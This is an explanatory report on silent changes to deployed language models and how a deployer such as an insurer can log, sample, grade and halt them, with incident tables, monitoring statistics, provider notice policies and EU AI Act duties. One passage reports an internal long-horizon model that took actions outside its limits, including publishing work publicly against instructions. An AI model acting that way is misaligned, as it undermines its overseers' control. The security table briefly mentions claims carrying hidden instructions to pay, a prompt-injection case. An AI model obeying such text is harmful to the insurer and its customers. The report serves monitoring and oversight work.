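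In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts much of Anthropic's reasoning but still thinks the decision was a serious mistake. He argues that a hidden safeguard that affects only 0.03 per cent of requests, but makes people suspicious about 3 per cent, does more damage than a visible one that affects 0.3 per cent. The 3 per cent figure is illustrative. He also reminds critics that every AI company trains its models to hold back on some subjects in ways that users cannot see.

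The critics have the better argument about overseeing a deployed system, though that reply is a fair answer to anyone who expects complete openness. The card told customers that some answers would be worse, but not which ones. When the insurer's auditor finds a bad answer, she treats it as evidence about the model or its instructions. If the provider might have weakened that answer on purpose, she cannot tell whether to rewrite the prompt, change models or complain. The tests described earlier would not help her, because none of their prompts is about building AI.

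Anthropic backed down late on 10 June, the day after the release. It apologised and said that flagged requests would now visibly go to Opus 4.8, and that API customers would receive a reason for each refusal. A spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives because of the work on these safeguards. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says that people who use Claude's apps now see a notice and a label naming the model that answered. API customers have to set up the switch themselves, or the flagged request stops.

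Deployers who had just adopted Fable 5 soon lost access to it. Anthropic suspended access from 12 June to 1 July to comply with US export controls, according to a notice in a later Claude system prompt reproduced by Willison (2026).

### How long did the changes last?

| Change | Began | Ended | Duration | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, sycophancy | 24 April 2025 | About 29 April | About 5 days | OpenAI, partly from user feedback |
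| Claude, misrouting | 5 August 2025 | 4 September (fix); 18 September (last platform) | 30 days to the fix, 44 to the last platform | Users, then Anthropic |
| Claude, stray characters | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 days | Anthropic, while investigating users' complaints |
| Claude, compiler error | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 12 September (last dated rollback) | 17 or 18 days | Anthropic for one model, users for another |
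| Claude Code, lower effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 days | Users |
| Claude Code, lost reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 days | Users, then Anthropic |
| Claude Code, length limit | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 days | Anthropic, in tests prompted by complaints |
| Grok, ignored sources | Not stated | By 23 February 2025 | Unknown | Users who read the prompt |
| Grok, "white genocide" | 14 May 2025 | By 15 May | Under 2 days | Users of X could see the posts; xAI does not say who raised the alarm |
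| Grok, old instructions | 7 July 2025 | 8 July | 16 hours | xAI says that it observed the responses |
| Fable 5, hidden safeguard | 9 June 2026 | About 11 June | About 2 days | Readers of the system card |

The durations cover both noticing a problem and fixing it. Users noticed the lower reasoning effort soon after 4 March, and Anthropic spent most of the 34 days trying other remedies and reconsidering its decision. Complaints about the misrouting began within days, but about three weeks passed before Anthropic investigated. OpenAI took about two days to see that GPT-4o had a problem and about two more to remove the update.

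The most obvious faults ended soonest. Anyone can see without statistics that a chatbot should not call itself MechaHitler, but a fault that affects one request in 125 looks like bad luck to the person who encounters it. Eleven changes at three companies are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is worrying for the insurer, because a wrongful refusal in a polite, well-written letter is not obvious at all.

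### Did customers have notice, and did the checks work?

Premise 2 is that deployers often get no notice of a change. Of these eleven changes, Anthropic explained one in the product and disclosed another in a system card. The first Grok instruction was visible to anyone who read the prompt. OpenAI chose not to announce its update, and the companies mention no advance notice of the other seven in their accounts.

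Notice would hardly have helped with the infrastructure bugs. Anthropic could have announced its traffic change on 29 August, but it did not know the change would do harm, and customers would have had no reason to worry. Premise 2 is usually an argument about secrecy or poor communication, but in these cases the provider did not know about the problems either. Even a contract requiring notice of every known problem would therefore have left the insurer uninformed.

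The incidents do not show how often customers get no notice of a change, because hardly any of the accounts include the number of other changes the company made. OpenAI comes closest, reporting five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the model's first year and describing the rollback of one. Some of the others may have caused smaller problems that nobody noticed.

The evidence for premise 3, that automatic checks miss some harmful changes, is stronger. Six of the eleven changes got past serious testing: the sycophantic update, the three infrastructure bugs, the lost reasoning and the length limit. Two of the other five were deliberate. Anthropic's tests detected a small loss from lower reasoning effort, but Anthropic decided the extra speed was worth it, and the hidden safeguard was also intentional. The remaining three were at xAI. One employee made a change without consulting anyone,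 someone else bypassed the review for another, and xAI did not say in its explanation which tests it ran on the July update.

Engineers at these companies knew which tests to add because people had already complained. OpenAI now tests for sycophancy, Anthropic tests for stray characters, and a broader set of evaluations caught the length limit. A sceptic could argue that each company has now closed the gap, and that the failures show only that the earlier tests were too narrow, not that people were necessary. However, Anthropic improved its evaluations in autumn 2025, and different faults still got through in spring 2026. Two rounds at one company are not much evidence, and the second affected a different part of its software, but this is what one would expect if companies write tests for the failures they have already thought of.

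### The faults that nobody reported

These incidents became public because somebody noticed them and a company chose to explain them. Most of the explanations come from the companies, which have reasons to prefer some causes to others. An unauthorised edit is a less embarrassing explanation for xAI than a decision by its managers, and outsiders cannot check Anthropic's statement that it never intentionally degrades its models. Some critics have interests too. Lambert works on open models, whose developers gain when customers lose trust in closed ones.

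Anthropic's 2025 post-mortem gives some evidence of the faults that the public record leaves out. In December 2024, the company's engineers found that the software sometimes dropped the most probable token at a temperature of zero, and they added a workaround. Anthropic mentions this only because removing the workaround the following August exposed the compiler error. The misrouting ran at 0.8 per cent for more than three weeks, while complaints looked normal, until an unrelated change made it up to twenty times more frequent. Without that change, Anthropic might have found it much later, if at all.

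Seven of the eleven changes affected the providers' own products and tools, not the API that the insurer uses. People who chat with Claude or ChatGPT every day know how it usually answers, and they can compare experiences online when it gets worse. But a claimant whom the insurer wrongly refuses gets one letter and has nothing to compare it with.

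## What does monitoring a deployed system involve?

A claimant sees only their own refusal letter, but the insurer has all of them and can compare this month's refusals with last month's. For this monitoring to work, the insurer has to keep records, have people read them and give somebody the power to act on what they find.

### NIST's survey of the field

The March 2026 report for NIST by Rao and colleagues draws on a review of 87 papers and three online workshops that NIST held in April and May 2025. One workshop was for 33 experts from US federal agencies, another for 26 outside experts, and the largest for 157 people who build, host, use, test or study AI systems. The report gives the total as over 250, but these figures add up to 216. NIST did not record the sessions, so the quotations come from notes. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements into six categories of monitoring.

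| Category | What it checks | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | The share of test claims that the model decides correctly |
| Operational | Whether the service stays available and consistent | Response times and failed requests |
| Human factors | Whether the system is transparent to people and gives them good output | Whether customers understand their refusal letters |
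| Security | Whether attackers can exploit the system | Claims that contain hidden instructions to pay |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and policies | Whether each refusal letter mentions the right to appeal |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether the system has wider effects on people | Whether refusals are concentrated in poorer districts |

The insurer's IT department probably already does operational monitoring, because companies monitored ordinary software this way long before they used language models. But a model can answer every request within two seconds and still refuse valid claims.

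Participants said they lacked trusted methods for monitoring deployed systems. Each use of AI needs its own measures, which makes standard tools hard to build, and the correct answers needed to check a system often arrive late or never. One participant found it unclear what people were supposed to do after detecting an anomaly. Participants also had little visibility into the products they bought, and suppliers released new features faster than participants could check them.

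Incentives were another problem. One participant said that companies would not build monitoring unless customers would pay for it, and another said that nobody had much reason to report incidents. Internal rules can also cause delays. One participant described waiting months for approval of studies that were exempt from the usual rules on human subjects. Monitoring also takes money, computing power and qualified staff, who are hard to hire.

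Rao and colleagues did not measure how common these problems are, and their literature review stopped in June 2025. But NIST's *New Report*, which announced their findings, still lists how often to monitor and how to balance automated and human checks as open questions. The insurer therefore has to develop its own procedure.

### Keeping a record of each decision

For each claim, the insurer should log the time, the text it sent, the system prompt, the settings, the model name it requested, any version identifier in the response, and the answer. Later it can add any complaint, appeal or staff correction. If somebody discovers in October that a fault began on 3 September, the insurer can then find every claim the model has decided since that date.

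The insurer cannot always tell from a version identifier how its request was handled. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but only two published a central list of the snapshots behind their aliases. None disclosed in its responses how it had routed a request. During the routing fault at Anthropic in 2025, for example, a customer's log would probably have shown the same model name whether a request went to the right server or the wrong one. Recording the exact time of each request is therefore useful, because the insurer can compare it with the dates in any explanation the provider later gives.

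Logs can easily end up in different places. An insurer's claims software may hold the customer's text, while another program holds the model's answer and the complaints department holds the appeal. If the insurer puts the same claim number on all three records, staff can match them.

### Testing old claims and sampling new ones

The insurer's nightly test covers only last year's claims. To find out how the model handles today's, staff have to read some of them.

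A random sample gives a fair estimate of the overall error rate, but most of the claims in it will be routine payments. A stratified sample takes a chosen number from each group. Suppose the model pays 700 claims a day, refuses 200 and refers 100 to staff. Reviewers read 100 payments and 100 refusals, and find 4 wrong payments and 10 wrong refusals. The model therefore made about 28 wrong payments and 20 wrong refusals that day, or 48 errors in 900 automatic decisions (5.3 per cent). Dividing the 14 errors by the 200 claims in the sample would give 7 per cent, which is too high because reviewers read a larger share of the refusals, where errors were more common.

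*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a similar routine for short texts that explain recommendations. People review about 300 of them a week. The sample includes texts that an automated grader passed, sent for revision or rejected, with extra weight on newer catalogue items, where the team thinks drift is most likely. During a large online trial, the grader's agreement with people stayed within the normal range on every measure, so nobody adjusted it. But the weekly reviews repeatedly found kinds of failure that did not show up in the agreement scores, and fixing them required changes to the grading rules. At the insurer, reviewers might find that letters are accurate but incomprehensible, a problem that a grader checking only accuracy would not detect.

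### Grading by machine and by people

An automated grader is a model that judges another model's output. It can read all 1,000 of the insurer's daily decisions, but its reliability varies greatly.

*DART* (2026), a study of harmful shifts in model answers, compared an automated grader with two people on 200 examples. The grader flagged 80.4 per cent of the cases that the people marked as harmful, and they agreed with 84.5 per cent of its flags. On a scale that discounts chance agreement, the score was 0.66 between the grader and the people's joint judgement, and 0.72 between the two people.

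*Catching One in Five* (2026) reports a much worse result for a working assistant that takes orders for food and drink companies in South-East Asia. In one batch of conversations, the built-in grader caught only 2 of the 9 recurring problems that people found by reading the transcripts. In a batch of 100 rounds, it marked nothing as a failure, while people confirmed 23 separate defects. The grader scored only whether the assistant understood the customer, used the brand's voice and personalised its replies. An assistant that charged for two coffees when the customer had ordered one could still get full marks for brand voice.

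These percentages aren't directly comparable, because one study counted individual cases and the other counted types of problem. The tasks also differed, since the grader in *DART* looked for one defined kind of harm, while the people reading the restaurant transcripts were free to notice anything. An insurer should expect results like *DART*'s only for errors it has told the grader to look for.

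Even a grader that good would raise many false alarms at the insurer. *DART*'s figures imply that about half of its 200 examples were harmful, whereas only 5 per cent of the insurer's decisions are wrong. At the same rates of hits and false alarms, the grader would flag about 40 of the insurer's 50 wrong decisions each day and about 145 of its 950 correct ones. Fewer than a quarter of the flagged decisions would be wrong. The grader would still be useful, because staff who read all 185 flagged decisions would find 40 errors, compared with about 10 in a random sample of 200. But they would miss the other 10, so the insurer still needs a random sample.

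*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) proposes a more formal combination, in which a machine grades every decision, people grade some of them, and the differences between the two are used to correct the machine's overall result. The better the machine's grades predict the human ones, the fewer human reviews are needed. If the grader performed as in *DART* and people read 200 of each day's 1,000 decisions, the insurer could get the same precision with only about a tenth fewer reviews, because the grader would raise more than three false alarms for every real error it caught.

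The grader may also change. If the share of decisions it marks as wrong rises from 18 to 25 per cent, either the claims model or the grader could be responsible. *Who Drifted* (2026) suggests keeping a fixed set of old outputs that people have already graded and regularly having the current grader mark them again. The outputs and the human grades never change, so if the gap between the grader's marks and the human ones shifts by more than chance would explain, the grader has changed. For the insurer, a few hundred old decisions would be enough. It must store the model's original answers as well as the claims, because if the current model decided the claims again, a change in either the claims model or the grader could affect the marks.

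### A fault that hides in the daily figures

Suppose staff review a random 200 claims a day, and 5 per cent of the model's decisions are normally wrong. They should find about 10 errors a day, but the number varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 3. If a fault raises the error rate to 5.8 per cent, staff should find 11.6 errors a day on average. But they would often find 12 or 13 without the fault, so one day's count is unlikely to reveal it.

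The earlier formula for comparing two separate samples shows how much evidence they need.

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.058 × 0.942) / 0.008² ≈ 12,500

The insurer needs about 12,500 reviewed claims from before the fault and 12,500 from after it. At 200 reviews a day, the second group takes about two months to collect. In that time, the fault causes 8 extra wrong decisions among the 1,000 claims handled each day, or about 500 in total.

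The insurer can detect the fault sooner by updating its evidence every day. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring as detecting when a stream of results changes, with a trade-off between false alarms and delay. In one traditional method, staff keep a running total. Each day, they add the number of errors they found and subtract 10.8, midway between 10 and 11.6. They reset the total to zero if it falls below zero, and raise an alarm if it reaches 21. With a normal error rate of exactly 5 per cent, this should give about one false alarm a year and detect the fault after a little over three weeks on average. It is faster because the insurer treats the normal rate as known and can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. But a flood that brought in harder claims could also raise the alarm, even if the model had not changed.

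Repeating an ordinary test every day would cause the false alarms discussed earlier. *Who Drifted* describes an even riskier habit, in which teams compare a grader with people at the 5 per cent significance level every time a new observation arrives.

A fixed limit is simpler, but it can be far too high. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) gives the example of starting a formal review when people override more than 15 per cent of an automated grader's judgements. If the insurer applied the same limit to its claims model, the error rate could triple before anyone investigated.

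### Why targeted samples and complaints can be faster

The fault may affect only one kind of claim. Suppose all 8 extra errors a day occur among 40 claims for leaks. The error rate for leaks rises from 5 to 25 per cent, but a random sample of 200 includes only about 8 leak claims a day. If staff read all 40, they can detect the change with about 46 leak claims from before the fault and 46 from after it, which takes just over a day once the fault begins. If the insurer watches ten kinds of claim and uses a stricter threshold to limit false alarms, it needs about 80 leak claims, or two days. Targeting particular kinds of claim would not help if the extra errors were spread evenly across all claims, or if the insurer had not thought to treat leaks as a separate kind.

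Customers can complain about any of the 1,000 decisions, including the 800 that staff don't read. Suppose the insurer normally upholds 5 complaints a day, and the fault wrongly affects 8 customers a day, of whom 2 complain successfully. The insurer would then uphold 98 complaints over two weeks instead of 70, when chance would normally move the total by only about 8 either way. Customers take time to complain, so the insurer would notice somewhat later. But customers can also explain the problem, for example by pointing out that the letter cites a clause about slow leaks when the pipe burst. Users' complaints also helped reveal the faults in Claude described earlier.

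However, complaints are a biased sample. Customers rarely complain when the insurer pays them too much. Rao and colleagues cite research that people may not report a problem if reporting is burdensome or they don't know they can. The insurer should therefore explain in every refusal letter how to complain, and count complaints by type, but it should not treat a month with few complaints as proof that the model is working.

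### Stopping the system and repairing the damage

One NIST workshop participant asked who could act on a problem once somebody had found it. The insurer needs to name that person, with a deputy for nights and holidays, and decide in advance what they may do without asking anyone else.

A complete halt would return all 83 hours of daily work to staff, so a manager may hesitate to order one in response to 21 points on a running total. Smaller measures are easier to use early. Sending only the 40 leak claims to staff would add a little over three hours of work a day, and holding refusal letters until evening would add almost none.

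OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which monitoring led the company to suspend use of a model. Staff had limited access to an internal model designed to work for long periods without supervision. Monitoring showed that the model sometimes took actions outside its limits, which the tests before deployment had not revealed. OpenAI paused access and used the incidents to write new tests. It also trained the model to follow instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work until a user has checked it. When OpenAI recreated a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access.

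This supports premise 3, that automatic checks miss some harmful behaviour, although the model was new and had not drifted. It also shows that a halt cannot undo everything. The model once published its work on a public site despite instructions to post it only internally. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but others had already seen and used the method. The account gives no figures for how often the failures happened or how long OpenAI took to notice them. OpenAI had advantages that the insurer lacks. It was both provider and deployer, so it could retrain the model and change its safeguards, and the pause affected its own staff rather than a thousand customers a day.

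The insurer can roll back its own system prompt and settings, but only the provider can restore old weights or repair the servers. So the insurer should have a fallback ready, either a second model that has passed the same tests or enough staff to take over the riskiest claims. After stopping the fault, it can use its log to find the affected claims, reopen them and pay what it owes.

It also has to report the incident to the provider, with examples and exact times, and explain it to the affected customers. Apart from any legal duty, it is less clear where else to report. Rao and colleagues list several public databases of AI incidents, but each has its own criteria, and workshop participants did not know whether bad model behaviour belonged in the same place as a security flaw.

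### Which of the 2026 frameworks have been tested?

Chishti and colleagues make the most practical proposal for deployers. The deployer first writes a "production contract", a list of measurable requirements for the model. In their example, complex database code must pass more than 95 per cent of its tests, and every piece of structured data must have the correct format. A "compatibility gate" then checks the model against these requirements for each type of risk, as described earlier, and any failure starts a review.

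Their small trial, described earlier, is the only test they report, and they chose the limits by intuition. Meeting a requirement of 100 per cent also doesn't rule out failures. If the insurer's model formats all 300 test answers correctly, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, or 10 failures a day. A gate can block an update only if the deployer decides when to adopt it. If the provider has already replaced the model behind an alias, the insurer can only change its prompt, switch to its fallback or stop.

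Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a simple drift statistic:

D(t,t+1) = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_(t+1)(x)]

Here x is a request, and g_t(x) is the outcome that version t of the system chooses for it, such as paying, refusing or referring a claim. D is the share of requests for which the next version chooses a different outcome. The earlier update corrected 30 daily errors and introduced 20 new ones. Accuracy rose by one percentage point, but D is 5 per cent because 50 of the 1,000 outcomes changed. The insurer would then have a reason to read those 50 claims and find the ones about burst pipes.

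Abbas and colleagues say that a change in D is not necessarily bad, and that D cannot detect a different answer that leads to the same type of outcome. If the model still refuses a claim but now cites an invented clause, D stays the same. D is also noisy. In the insurer's null test, 78 of the 2,000 claims changed between right and wrong although the model had not changed, so D was already at least 3.9 per cent. The insurer should compare October's figure of at least 8 per cent with the null test, not with zero. Abbas and colleagues describe their paper as conceptual and do not test D.

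*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) examines failures that leave the measurements looking normal. Of 36 public incidents, Bajaj classifies 19 (53 per cent) as silent, meaning that no alert went off and people found the problem through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. She also sorts failures into six classes: model drift, infrastructure, integration with other software, evaluation, safety and compliance, and operations. These classes could help the insurer look for gaps. For example, its nightly test might run perfectly but contain too few flood claims, which would be an evaluation failure.

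The 53 per cent figure is weak evidence about how often monitoring fails. Bajaj defines evaluation failures as silent, so all five incidents in that class count towards it automatically. Without them, the share is 14 of 31, or 45 per cent. She also chose and labelled the incidents herself, and many came from court documents and regulators, which record severe cases. A second person classified 20 of them in the same way, which tests how clear the classes are, but the sample could still be atypical.

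Bajaj also suggests a "failure budget" of at most 5 severity-weighted failures per 1,000 requests for customer-facing systems, and 1 per 1,000 for critical decisions such as granting credit. The insurer makes 50 errors per 1,000, so even if all were of medium severity, it would have ten times the failures allowed by the looser limit on its first day. That may be a fair judgement of the insurer, but Bajaj has not tested whether these limits lead to better decisions, and her worked example contains an arithmetic error. Five weighted failures in 100,000 critical requests should use 5 per cent of the budget, but her table shows 50 per cent and a warning.

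### What the provider and the deployer can each see

The provider can inspect the weights, servers, routing and safety filters, and it can compare traffic from many customers. If several customers start getting strange characters at the same hour, it can look for a common cause. The insurer sees only its own requests and answers, but it has the policy, the photographs of the damage and the result of the appeal, so it can discover that a fluent, polite refusal was wrong. The provider would not normally know this unless the insurer told it.

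Combining the two sets of information would make faults easier to find. The insurer could supply the times of its wrong refusals, and the provider could check which servers had handled them. Privacy makes this difficult, because claims contain details of people's homes, finances and health. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that companies may not be allowed to share logs containing personal data without consent, and that a provider's promises to its business customers can also prevent sharing. Removing names may not be enough, since the time and details of a request can still identify someone.

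*Post-Deployment Observability as a Foundation for Well-Being-Aligned Human–AI Co-Evolution* (Skumanich and Kim, 2026) proposes monitoring aggregate patterns, without tracking individual users or looking inside the model. Software would look for signs such as a sudden rise in output or the same text structure appearing in unrelated tasks, and people would interpret them. For example, the insurer could share its hourly refusal rate with the provider without revealing any customer's claim. The proposal is conceptual. It aims to avoid storing raw content, but the insurer has to keep its claims and letters to correct mistakes. An aggregate figure could show that refusals for leaks had doubled on Tuesday, but somebody would still have to read the claims to find out whether those refusals were wrong.

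## What do providers and laws guarantee about later changes?

The insurer would have fewer faults to trace if its model could not change unnoticed. It could use a fixed version, wait for notice of the next one and test the new version before switching. Whether this can replace continuing oversight depends on what providers promise and what the law requires of them.

### What a snapshot fixes

Anthropic makes the clearest promise, but it covers only a model's weights and configuration. Anthropic can still change the surrounding systems, including the request router and the sampling logic (the software that picks each token). If a customer notices odd behaviour from a previously stable model, Anthropic says an infrastructure update is the most likely cause. The three faults of summer 2025 were all in this surrounding software. An insurer using a Claude snapshot that August could have had the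 weights it was promised while some of its claims went to the wrong servers.

OpenAI also offers snapshots to keep a model's performance and behaviour consistent. However, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the reference page for a model released in September 2026, lists only one version, gpt-6-astra, which has no date. OpenAI calls this the default snapshot, so it is presumably fixed, but customers cannot choose a dated version instead.

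Two related models also changed while keeping their names. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI repaired a bug in how they encoded images and advised customers who send images to run their evaluations again. If the insurer had been sending photographs of damage, a picture of a wet ceiling that led to a refusal on Thursday might have led to a payment on Friday.

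Google uses the loosest wording, telling developers that its stable models "usually don't change", which allows exceptions such as the rerouting of gemini-3.7-flash. Developers also can't rely on model names on Google Cloud to tell whether a model will change. In March 2026, the service listed an auto-updated alias and the stable version it pointed to under the same name, gemini-2.5-pro.

Customers have also lost some of the tools for checking these promises. GPT-6 Astra does not return log probabilities, which rules out log probability tracking, and it does not let customers set the temperature. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* records that the company removed the temperature setting from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026. Chauvin and colleagues ran the cheap border-input test at temperature zero, so customers cannot run it in that form on either company's newest models. The insurer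 can still compare ordinary answers from different months, but it needs more requests to detect a small change.

### How much notice do customers get?

Every snapshot eventually stops working. The table shows what the three companies promise before that happens, and before they move an alias.

| Provider | Notice before an alias moves | Notice before retirement | What a request gets afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
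| OpenAI | For chat-latest, a changelog entry on the day | At least 6 months for generally available models, 3 months for specialised variants, and as little as 2 weeks for previews | An error |
| Anthropic | No stated period; older aliases typically moved within a week of a release | At least 60 days for publicly released models | An error |
| Google | 2 weeks, by email, for names ending in "latest" | At least 2 weeks for previews; Google Cloud typically publishes a retirement date when it releases a stable model | Usually an error on Google Cloud; a newer model in the case of gemini-3.7-flash |

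OpenAI allows itself to give less notice when safety or compliance requires it. On 14 October 2026 it announced that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their smaller versions would shut down on 14 January 2027. That is three months' notice, although these models do not look like specialised variants. OpenAI may have a reason that fits its policy, but it doesn't give one in its list of shutdowns. A customer on OpenAI's developer forum complained that the shutdown came "without required notice". The shutdown includes gpt-4o-2024-08-06, the snapshot that Chauvin and colleagues monitored for six months without detecting a change.

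Providers can change their policies too. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* promised as much notice as reasonably possible when safety required an early shutdown. By November, OpenAI had removed that promise. GPT-5 was due to shut down on 11 December, and OpenAI had also changed its recommended replacement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol. An insurer that had spent the summer testing GPT-5.6 Sol could still have switched to it, but it would no longer have been the replacement OpenAI recommended.

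Anthropic has kept close to its minimum notice period. Each retirement it announced between February and November 2026 came with 60 to 62 days' notice, whereas Claude Opus 3 had 189 days in 2025. Anthropic emails the notice to customers who use its own API, but those who buy Claude through a cloud company have to look up the retirement date themselves, and it may differ from Anthropic's.

Sixty days is plenty of time to run 2,000 test claims, but it may be too short if the new model fails and the insurer has to rewrite its instructions, find another provider and get the result approved. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity that keeps a retired model available for longer, but customers have to negotiate for it.

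Once a provider shuts down a model, an error is safer for the insurer than an unannounced switch to a newer model. After an error, claims pile up, somebody notices within the hour, and staff take over. If the provider sends the requests to a newer model instead, the insurer keeps sending letters written by a model that nobody there has approved. A business that cannot tolerate an interruption might prefer the switch, provided it had tested the newer model.

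Using a snapshot therefore turns many surprise changes into scheduled ones, so the insurer should use one. It will still have to change models when the provider retires the snapshot. Anthropic, for example, retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, fourteen months after the date in the snapshot's name.

### What the contract adds

These notice periods mostly cover the withdrawal of a model. A mid-2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement made a narrower promise about changes to a service that continues. If an update materially reduced what the service could do, OpenAI would email the customer, who then had five business days to give thirty days' notice of termination. The promise excluded beta features.

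This would not have helped with the burst-pipe refusals. The update that caused them raised the model's overall accuracy, so the customer would have found it hard to argue that the update had materially reduced anything. The customer's only remedy was to leave, with no right to the old version or an explanation.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) contain no promise to announce changes in a model's behaviour. They make customers responsible for overseeing OpenAI's agentic features, with checks that suit the task and its possible consequences. A customer can therefore have a contractual duty to oversee an agent without any right to be told that it has changed.

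Better notices would solve only part of the problem. Chishti and colleagues observe that release notes describe general improvements and do not address a particular customer's rules on format or error handling. OpenAI could not have warned the insurer about burst pipes unless it had tested burst-pipe claims. Chishti and colleagues also mention a proposal for version numbers based on "behavioural fingerprints", compact records of how a model performs on many tasks. A customer could use these numbers to see that two versions differ, but would still need its own tests to learn whether the difference matters to it.

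### Running the model in-house

A deployer can go further and run a downloadable model on machines it controls. It keeps a copy of the weights and decides when they or the serving software change. A provider then can't retire the model or substitute a different one under the same name.

Renting an open model from a hosting company does not give the same control. Most of the changes Chauvin and colleagues suspected were on such endpoints.

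Staffing and model choice are bigger obstacles to running a downloaded model than computing costs. At GPT-6 Sol's standard prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the insurer's 1,000 daily claims would cost about $3 a day if each used 1,000 tokens of input and 100 of output. A rented server at an assumed $2 an hour would cost $48 a day, or about $17,500 a year, which is sixteen times as much but still less than the salary of the engineer who would have to look after it. The insurer would also have to do without Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's flagship models, because their owners don't release the weights. If the best downloadable model decided 93 per cent of claims correctly, against 95 per cent for the hosted one, keeping the model stable would mean 20 extra errors a day.

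Self-hosting also makes the insurer responsible for repairs. Developers have had to fix serious security flaws in vLLM, a popular program for serving models. An insurer that never updates such a program leaves known flaws in place. Installing a fix changes the serving stack, so the insurer should run its regression test again. It can do so before the fix goes live, while a customer of a hosted model usually can't test changes in advance.

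An insurer that hosts its own model makes the changes itself, which removes most of the support for premise 2, that deployers often get no notice. Self-hosting weakens premise 1 much less, because an unchanged model still has to deal with the flood and the court ruling.

### Why a provider might change a model without warning

Providers should release some changes without waiting for customers to finish testing. If criminals discover a phrase that makes a model help with fraud, giving customers two weeks' notice of the repair lets the criminals use the phrase for two more weeks. Other people may also learn the method from a detailed notice. Software companies have long had the same problem with security flaws, and they commonly repair a flaw before publishing its details.

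Announcing a change can also help people misuse a system, even when nothing was broken. If a provider announces that it has adjusted a classifier to stop a new kind of scam, it invites scammers to probe the change. Anthropic worried about such probing when it hid a safeguard in Claude Fable 5.

The third reason is that a known fault does harm every day it stays in place. Suppose a bug causes 20 wrong refusals a day at the insurer, and the provider has a repair ready. Two weeks' notice would mean 280 more wrong refusals. The insurer has to weigh these against the risk that an untested repair causes new errors. If there is a one in ten chance that the repair adds 30 errors a day, and the insurer takes five days to find out, the expected number of added errors is 15, so the repair should go ahead at once. But if the original bug caused only one wrong refusal a day, waiting would mean 14 more,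 and the two risks would be about equal. For an optional improvement, such as a friendlier tone, the insurer loses little by waiting.

Customers can also use only a limited number of announcements. Providers constantly adjust servers, routing and software, and a customer who received forty notices a week would soon stop reading them.

These arguments support changing a model quickly, but they are much weaker as reasons for never telling anyone. OpenAI repaired its image bug without making customers wait and then told them which models to retest. A provider that tightens a safeguard could likewise announce the date and the broad subject, such as "requests involving arson", without revealing the threshold. Determined attackers will discover the change by probing anyway, and the insurer would learn why the model had begun refusing requests about suspicious fires. However, if a vulnerability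 remains open elsewhere, even a vague notice might help an attacker, which justifies delaying the notice until the repair is complete.

To avoid flooding customers with notices, providers could publish every change in a machine-readable log and send emails only about changes likely to alter answers. They would sometimes misjudge which changes those are, as Anthropic did with a routine traffic change in August 2025, but customers could still compare the logged date with their own records.

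### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, but as of December 2026, those duties do not yet apply. An amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery.

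Even then, they would probably not cover the insurer's claims model. For insurance, Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance, and does not mention household claims. EU data protection law already gives people a right to human intervention in many significant decisions made entirely by machine, so a customer might be able to have a person review a refusal. But that right does not require anyone to tell the insurer that its model has changed.

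Suppose instead that a software company sells life insurers a system that sorts applicants into risk bands. The system would be high-risk, so under Article 14 the company must design it to let people oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, spot anomalies and unexpected performance, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

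Under Article 26, the life insurer, as deployer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also follow the instructions for use, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the supplier and the authorities and suspend use. The Act treats a financial institution's monitoring duty as met if it follows the internal governance rules in financial services law, so a life insurer may have less new work here than a recruitment agency.

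Article 72 requires the system's supplier to monitor it after sale. The supplier must collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life, some of it from deployers, and check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Under both articles, information goes mainly from the deployer to the supplier. A life insurer that finds strange results may have to report them, but Article 72 doesn't require the supplier to announce an update that caused them.

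The Act's strongest control over updates is the requirement for a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This assessment is the formal check that a system meets the high-risk requirements. A modification is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it either affects the system's compliance with those requirements or alters its intended purpose. Changes that the supplier planned and documented in the first assessment do not count, even if the system continues to learn in use.

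Suppose the instructions for the risk-band system declare an accuracy of 92 per cent, and an update lowers its actual accuracy from 94 to 93 per cent and puts more diabetics in the wrong band. If the system still meets every requirement, the supplier needs no new assessment, and none of these articles clearly obliges it to tell the life insurer. If accuracy falls to 85 per cent, the declared figure is wrong, and Article 20 requires a supplier that has reason to consider its system non-compliant to correct it and inform deployers. The smaller change might also trigger these duties if the errors affecting diabetics amounted to unlawful discrimination, but somebody would first have to find those errors.

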